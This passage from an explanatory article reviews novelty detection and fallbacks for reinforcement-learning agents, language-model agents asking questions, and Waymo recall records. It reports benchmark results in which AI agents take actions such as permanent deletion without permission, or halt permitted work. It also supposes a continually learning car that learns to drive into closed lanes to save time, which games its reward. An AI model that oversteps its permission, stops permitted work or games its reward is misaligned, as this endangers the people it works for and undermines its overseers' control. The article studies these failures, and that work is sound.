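Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five agents had learned different good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar networks. Matching the other signals' performance on those networks therefore required a tolerant threshold, which missed real problems. The value networks avoid this because they all judged the same policy. The input detector was by far the fastest to train, taking under eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each agent and four for each value network.

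Rotman and colleagues suggest that the disagreement signals might also catch a badly trained agent when the data have not shifted, but their results don't show this benefit. On familiar networks, the protected versions scored lower than Pensieve alone, so falling back did more harm than good on average. However, Pensieve had learned those networks well, so there were few learning failures to catch.

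A fallback also has to work in situations that nobody foresaw. Buffer-Based had already worked well on many networks, and a warehouse robot can usually stop, but stopping is dangerous for a car on a motorway. In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) had a simulated car improvise a response. When an autoencoder's error rose too far, the car tried actions and favoured those that slowed or reversed the rise. It found a response in under two seconds and avoided objects it had not met in training. The method assumes that familiar-looking situations are safer, which is false when a glass door looks like an open aisle.

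### Matching signals to causes

The signals should respond differently to the three causes. In the table, "tested" means an experiment supports the entry in at least some settings, and "reasoned" means the entry follows only from how the signal works.

| Situation | Distance from training inputs | Disagreement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment change that looks new | Rises (tested) | Often rises (tested) | Rises (tested) |
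| Environment change that looks familiar, such as the glass door | Low until the agent acts (reasoned) | Low until the agent acts (reasoned) | Rises after the agent acts (tested) |
| Place that training never reached | Rises (reasoned) | Rises (tested) | Rises (tested) |
| Situation the agent has forgotten | Low (reasoned) | Rises only if the copies differ in what they forgot (reasoned) | Low if the world model still remembers (reasoned) |

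The main weakness of prediction error is that it detects a change only after the agent has acted. In the glass door example, the world model predicts that the robot will move forward one metre, and the error appears only when the robot hits the glass. The signal can therefore prevent only later collisions. It is more useful for changes whose early effects are small, such as worn tyres that make the robot slide a little further each time it brakes.

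*OOD-RL-Bench* tested such changes on a simulated moon lander with a frozen policy. Mittag and colleagues introduced nine faults, each a third of the way through an episode, and compared eight detectors. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector's score after the fault is higher than its score from the same part of an undisturbed run. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

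The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for five of the faults. The false alarm column gives the share of ordinary steps that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the faulty ones. The delay, which uses each detector's own threshold, is the average number of steps before the first alarm, with a maximum of 334.

| Fault | Best signal | AUROC | False alarms | Delay |
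|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Engine repeats an old command | Rarity of the readings in training | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement is larger | Prediction error | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Readings arrive late | Prediction error | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements change only when the main engine fires | Prediction error | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

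Prediction error was the best signal for all three faults that altered the lander's physics, including a gradual one not shown here. This supports the idea that a detector should take actions into account if it is meant to notice changes in their consequences. But even the best detector did little better than chance when the physics changed for only one action. Late readings were also hard to detect, because each was a normal reading from a few steps earlier.

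Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoided choosing a threshold by hand. Their detector treats an observation as familiar if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

Here z is the world model's summary of the scene, x is the current image, h is the history and h₀ is a blank history. The left side measures how much the image changes the model's prediction from the history. The right side measures how much the image helps the model when it has no history. The test raises an alarm when the left side is larger.

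The detector's false alarm rate was 1% or less in familiar environments. It reacted almost at once when the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, but it took 53 steps on average to react when a boxer lost the use of one arm. It could hardly detect a change in the damping of a four-legged robot's joints.

In the same work, Zollicoffer and colleagues tested poor exploration directly. In a small gridworld, the agent always walked through a door from left to right and almost never looked back at it. The researchers then disabled the goal on the right and counted an alarm as correct only if it concerned the goal. The detector's accuracy was 49%, because it also reacted to unfamiliar views around the door. After the agent trained from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. By the two sorting questions, the alarms about the door were correct too, since they revealed a gap in exploration.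 A developer therefore can't tell from a prediction error alone which cause is responsible. To find out, the developer could check whether the simulator can produce the flagged situation and whether the training log contains it.

Disagreement among value estimates also responds to poor exploration. In the University of Oxford experiments with lava, this disagreement was most useful for predicting catastrophes when the agents had trained on few levels.

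Forgetting is probably the hardest case to detect. If a robot trained on thousands of oil spills and then forgot how to handle them, an input detector will classify the next spill as familiar. A separate world model that still predicts skidding will also have low prediction error, because the floor behaves as it did in training. Disagreement between agents could reveal the problem, but agents that trained on the same material in the same order may all forget the same thing and agree on the wrong action. None of the nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* tests whether forgetting is detected, since they all alter the sensors, the engine or the physics. Developers could test this by choosing an agent whose earlier checkpoints handled oil and recording each signal while the final version drives into a spill.

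Limited capacity causes a similar problem. A network that represents oil and shadows the same way may make confident, consistent decisions about both. If the world model is also too small, its prediction errors will be high even in training, so high errors during deployment will fall below a threshold based on training runs.

### Flattering tests

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most tests of detectors use unrealistically simple faults. A typical test adds fresh random noise at every step or changes a constant such as gravity. A more realistic fault, such as a smudge on a camera lens, can cause errors that persist from one image to the next.

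To test this, they trained agents with random noise and then changed the noise's pattern over time but not its size. The prediction-error detector from Haider and colleagues, the leading method at the time, had an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected observations and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state. A new detector, DEXTER, which computes statistics over a window of ten steps, did better in most cases. In the pole-balancing task, however, prediction error did better on severe changes of the ordinary kind, scoring 0.90 to 1.00 compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. A new pattern of noise doesn't necessarily harm the agent, so some of the missed changes may not have mattered.

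Many signals also drift during an episode even if nothing goes wrong. For example, a moon lander's movements are harder to predict near the ground, so prediction errors may rise towards the end of every flight. A test that compares scores before and after a fault will count this drift as detection. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* had an AUROC of 0.90 by that method, but only 0.54 when its scores after the fault were compared with scores from the same part of undisturbed flights.

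Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew confirmed the problem in a larger comparison, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), which tested 15 detectors in six environments. When they labelled the later part of completely normal runs as faulty, eight detectors appeared to detect a fault. Their own detector, which compares a forward prediction with a backward one, had the highest AUROC after they corrected for drift. But a version with only the forward prediction did about as well and raised the alarm slightly sooner, so they recommend the simpler version.

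### The cost of false alarms

The prediction-error detector was slow in *OOD-RL-Bench* because its threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs. In the November comparison, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of normal steps would exceed it. With that threshold, the same kind of detector took 12.5 steps on average to raise an alarm. Part of the difference may come from the tests, since the November average covers six environments and only four of the nine faults.

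With a 5% false alarm rate, a robot that takes 1,000 steps to deliver a box would raise about 50 false alarms per delivery. If one step in 10,000 is unknown, only about one alarm in 500 will be correct, even if the detector catches every unknown step. People who have to answer those alarms will soon stop taking them seriously.

To reduce false alarms, developers can require several alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues did. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur once in 8,000 steps. In practice they tend to cluster, so the improvement is smaller. Averaging the signal over time also helps but delays the warning. In the November comparison, averaging over 20 steps raised the new detector's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for medium-strength faults, but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. Those four extra steps may be too long a delay for a robot approaching a person,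 though they hardly matter for a slow leak.

### Asking a mentor for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help could fix the CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

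The first set of signals used the agent's uncertainty about its own actions, such as a low probability for its preferred action. The agent always did better when it asked for help based on these signals than when it had no help, even if it asked very rarely. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and seldom at the coin itself, which was the real difference from training.

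Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector of unusual inputs. It did only slightly better than the action signals when it used the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels, and clearly better when it used the agent's internal representation of the image. But the second version's requests for help seemed unrelated to the coin. Requests at random moments worked about as well as that version and significantly better than the action signals. They were spread over the whole level, so the mentor could often help before the agent missed the coin.

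To find out what the agent's internal state contained, the researchers trained two more systems to decide when to ask, this time on the levels with the moved coin. The system that used the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The system that used the agent's internal state asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and it tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the agent's network didn't represent the coin at all. If so, its internal state can't be used to detect a moved coin, just as the car in the earlier example can't react to an ambulance it doesn't represent.

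A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025), suggests that this result isn't specific to CoinRun. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included grid puzzles, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Among decision rules trained directly on the test environments, those that used the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 than those that used only the agent's internal information.

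Danesh and colleagues also found a way to choose a threshold without an expert or any deployment data. They trained a weaker copy of the agent on only a few tasks and used the original as the expert. A threshold that worked well for this pair usually worked well for the original agent and the real expert. However, developers need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in deployment, which they may not have if they don't know what will change.

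### Language-model agents that should ask

Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, but they often don't notice that they need to. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of the gaps became apparent only after the agent started work. A simulated colleague supplied a missing fact if the agent asked about it specifically.

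With all the facts, the four models tested in April 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, they solved 4–24%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. To penalise both silence and excessive questions, the benchmark combines precision P, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall R, the share of gaps that the agent resolves:

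score = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking so many questions that only 8% are relevant scores 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. Models newer than those in the main test may ask better questions.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether agents can judge what they have permission to do, rather than whether they notice missing knowledge. In one of its 156 scenarios, an agent told to clean up a folder must decide whether it may permanently delete a file. The ten models tested stopped in 19–29% of the cases where most human judges would have gone ahead, and went ahead in 20–59% of the cases where most judges would have stopped.

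Those figures come from models judging a proposed action. When the same models had to carry out tasks with tools, they all stopped to ask less often, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who only asks an agent whether it would stop will therefore probably overestimate how often it does.

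## Records of deployed systems

In the tests described so far, a researcher usually chose what the agent would face. Records of deployed systems contain changes that nobody chose, at their real rates, but no undisturbed copies for comparison. Outsiders can often work out whether the training environment could have produced a situation, but they can hardly ever tell whether it came up during training, because they seldom see the training data.

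Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, have one of the more detailed public records. When Waymo recalls its cars, which usually means changing their software, it has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in the three reports discussed here, although it described each defect and the events that led to the recall. The reports also don't separate learned behaviour from rules that engineers wrote.

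### School buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a school bus but then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the car as being in the way and moved it on.

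School buses hadn't changed, so this wasn't an environment change. It looks more like the loss of an earlier ability, which might have been caught before release by running the old and new versions on the same encounters with school buses. But it is unclear from the report whether any learning failed. The case resembles forgetting if Waymo retrained a network and its predictions around buses got worse, but it is an ordinary software bug if the predictions were sound and a hand-written rule used them badly.

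Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and the corrected software reached the last car eight weeks later, on 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The fault may not explain every incident. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email NHTSA sent to Waymo that November, reports that the school district had documented 19 illegal passings in Austin alone. A year later NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

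### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones closing off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to cars wrongly prioritising avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software in June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in one.

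The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The three cars on 9 November entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). In the same week, another car appeared to try to drive round highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

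California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere, which affected five operating areas. Waymo's recall covered 4,488 cars, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

Waymo's training environment could probably have produced closures of this general kind, since roadworks are routine and a simulator can easily include cones, but it may not have produced these particular layouts. Only Waymo knows whether training included anything similar. The "and/or" in the report also matters because a car that doesn't recognise a closure needs different training from one that recognises it but drives in to avoid something it rates as worse.

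The problem returned after a targeted update, a little like KataGo losing to new rings after practising against old ones. That would suggest insufficient learning, in which the cars learned to handle particular closures but not what closures have in common. But the autumn closures may have differed from the spring ones in ways that neither the training data nor the simulator covered, and the public accounts don't describe them in enough detail to tell.

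The incidents also came in clusters. Five of the six April incidents happened on a single day. All seven May incidents also happened on a single day, as did the three near Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, so these 24 incidents amount to far fewer than 24 independent observations. A fleet can therefore expose a weakness quickly, but it may repeat the mistake several times before anyone can respond. Clustering also makes the rule of three less reliable, because the rule assumes that trials are independent.

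### A flooded road and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. A better novelty signal would probably not have helped, because the car detected the danger but responded badly.

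Waymo's software could detect floods, so floods were evidently foreseen, unlike the glass door. Training may have included too few floods on fast roads, or it may have included plenty but taught the wrong response. Or engineers may have written a rule to slow down for water, though slowing down is suitable only for shallow puddles. The report contains no evidence for one explanation over the others.

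The interim remedy was to keep the cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. Unlike domain randomisation, which widens the range of conditions covered in training, this remedy limits deployment to conditions the car can handle. Operators can use it without knowing why the car failed, but they need advance warning, which weather forecasts can provide for floods and road agencies can provide for planned construction.

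Waymo filed another recall together with the one for closed lanes, after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something temporarily blocked the officer from view. A simulator with officers and passing lorries could produce this combination, so it may be a case of poor exploration. But if the software kept no record of an instruction once the officer was out of sight, practice wouldn't have helped until engineers added a way to keep one. The cause would then be limited capacity, since the car would represent two different situations in the same way. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

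### What crash rates leave out

Waymo's overall safety figures are good. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company as reporting 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) says the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

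An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. An average can hide differences between places, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception.

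The incidents are consistent with these figures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, so they don't add to the crash count. Even 11 extra injury crashes would raise a total of 185 by only 6%. A low crash rate shows that the situations a car handles badly are rare or seldom end in a crash, but it doesn't show how the car performs in those situations.

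The useful measure here is the failure rate per closure, like the warehouse robot's failure rate per spill. The public record gives the number of closures that cars entered by mistake, but not the number they handled correctly. Eleven failures in six weeks could mean that the cars failed at one closure in ten or one in ten thousand. The average also covers all road users, but the people most at risk in a closed lane are the construction workers in it. California gave their presence as a reason for its ban.

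### The curse of rarity

A fleet can drive millions of miles and still collect little information about dangerous events, because they are so rare. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes this problem. The lack of data makes it hard to train a car for these events and to test whether the training worked.

Dangerous episodes are not only rare in training, but their effect on the network's weights can also be lost among the effects of ordinary driving. Each ordinary episode moves the weights a little, even though these movements may average out to zero. Suppose one episode in a million is dangerous and moves a weight by 1 in the right direction, while every other episode moves it by 1 in a random direction. After a million episodes, the random movements typically add up to about 1,000, while the useful movement is only 1. The useful total grows faster, but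 it takes about a trillion episodes to match the random one.

Liu and Feng prove a general result of this kind. Let ρ be the share of episodes that are safety-critical, and assume that the others contribute nothing on average. If the typical size of a movement is also the same in both kinds of episode, then

variance using all episodes ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only critical episodes

With ρ at one in a million, ignoring ordinary driving makes the estimate of how to change the weights at least a million times less variable. But it is hard to know which episodes to keep. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even a recording of a crash may be mostly uneventful driving with nothing useful in it.

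The curse of rarity therefore covers two of the three causes. Exploration is poor if a rare event never occurs in training, and learning is insufficient if the event occurs but ordinary driving has a much larger effect on the weights.

Validating safety at the human level takes hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, according to Liu and Feng. They put the human rate at about one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall slightly short even if they included no deaths. Some commentators want driverless cars to be up to 100 times safer than people, and showing a rate of one death per 10 billion miles would take 30 billion miles without a death.

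Simulation can reduce the driving distance needed, but the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a scene. In 2022 most such methods could handle only short scenes with few other road users.

Liu and Feng also wrote that driverless cars were still considerably less safe than human drivers. That has changed. Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to measure its rate of injury crashes, which human drivers have about four times per million miles. Deaths and failures at a particular kind of lane closure are still too rare to measure well. The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software, and those driven before the August 2025 release were poor evidence of how the cars would behave around school buses after it.

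### The case for learning after release

After the school-bus fault appeared in service, Waymo's engineers wrote and tested an update, which the company installed on every affected car. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning by itself instead of waiting for people to update it. Their argument requires a trustworthy reward signal after release and a world too complex for the agent to find the best policy with its capacity and time, as in the big world hypothesis. Under these conditions, they argue, a frozen policy can always be improved and will perform worse as the world changes. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance.

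One example from industry is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers show whether a suggestion was useful by accepting or ignoring it. The learning method needs feedback on the current version of the policy, so the company collects data and releases a new version every one and a half to two hours. Cursor Tab showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from showing them fewer unwanted ones.

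Lyft, which matches passengers with drivers, introduced a system in 2021 that updates its estimates from the results of its own matches. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Concerts and sports events also change demand in ways that are hard to predict. The system brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened waits for passengers. Before the global launch, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in live service and compare the results. These experiments provide a control, which the driverless-car records lack.

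Neither example isolates the benefit of continued learning. To measure that benefit, a company would have to compare two copies of the same trained system, one frozen and one still learning. Behdin and colleagues report no such comparison for Cursor Tab, and Lyft's gain may come partly from a better matching method.

The gains are also not measured separately for each cause of unknown situations. Behdin and colleagues name only the main challenge in each case, which is new situations for Cursor Tab and the effects of the agent's own actions for Lyft. An unfamiliar piece of code might use a library released last week, which would be an environment change. It might also follow an old pattern that training missed, or one that training covered but the model learned badly. Further learning could raise the acceptance rate by solving any of these problems, so a higher rate doesn't show which one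 it solved.

### Why the case is weaker for cars

A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, and a bad match delays a passenger by a few minutes. A car that learned about closed lanes by entering them would endanger construction workers each time. Its reward signal might also be misleading. The closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused no collisions, so an agent that lost reward only for crashes and delays could have learned to drive between the cones to save time. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where the feedback is reliable, and feedback about rare dangers on the road is often unreliable.

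Deployed systems also differ greatly in how much feedback they get. Cursor Tab gets hundreds of millions of requests a day, while Waymo's whole fleet had 11 known closed-lane incidents in about six weeks. Between such incidents, a car that kept learning would train almost entirely on ordinary traffic. In earlier experiments, agents that trained under similar conditions forgot dangers they had learned to avoid. Rehearsing stored examples reduces forgetting, but someone has to decide which examples to store.

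A policy that changes every two hours is also hard to validate. Lyft's researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". A fleet can't collect hundreds of millions of miles of evidence about a version that will be out of date within hours. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy is also unsafe, because it gets worse as the world changes and then depends on people to repair it. They recommend that developers monitor the agent continuously, keep a fallback policy ready, and disturb rewards and observations during development to see how the agent adapts.

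Waymo's record gives some support to both the case for continual learning and the case against it. Its school-bus fault lasted eight weeks from the first known case to the end of the repair, and a system that learned faster might have corrected it sooner. But a software update introduced the fault, and the update meant to repair it may not have fully worked. Both updates went through a slower process than continual learning would allow, and engineers could test each version before it reached the road.

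Developers can also let the fleet gather experience continuously but release a new policy only after it passes a fixed set of tests, including tests of old failures such as the school buses. This gives up some of the speed that Cursor Tab gains from its short cycles. It also protects against forgetting only in the situations the tests cover, so an untested skill could still disappear between versions.
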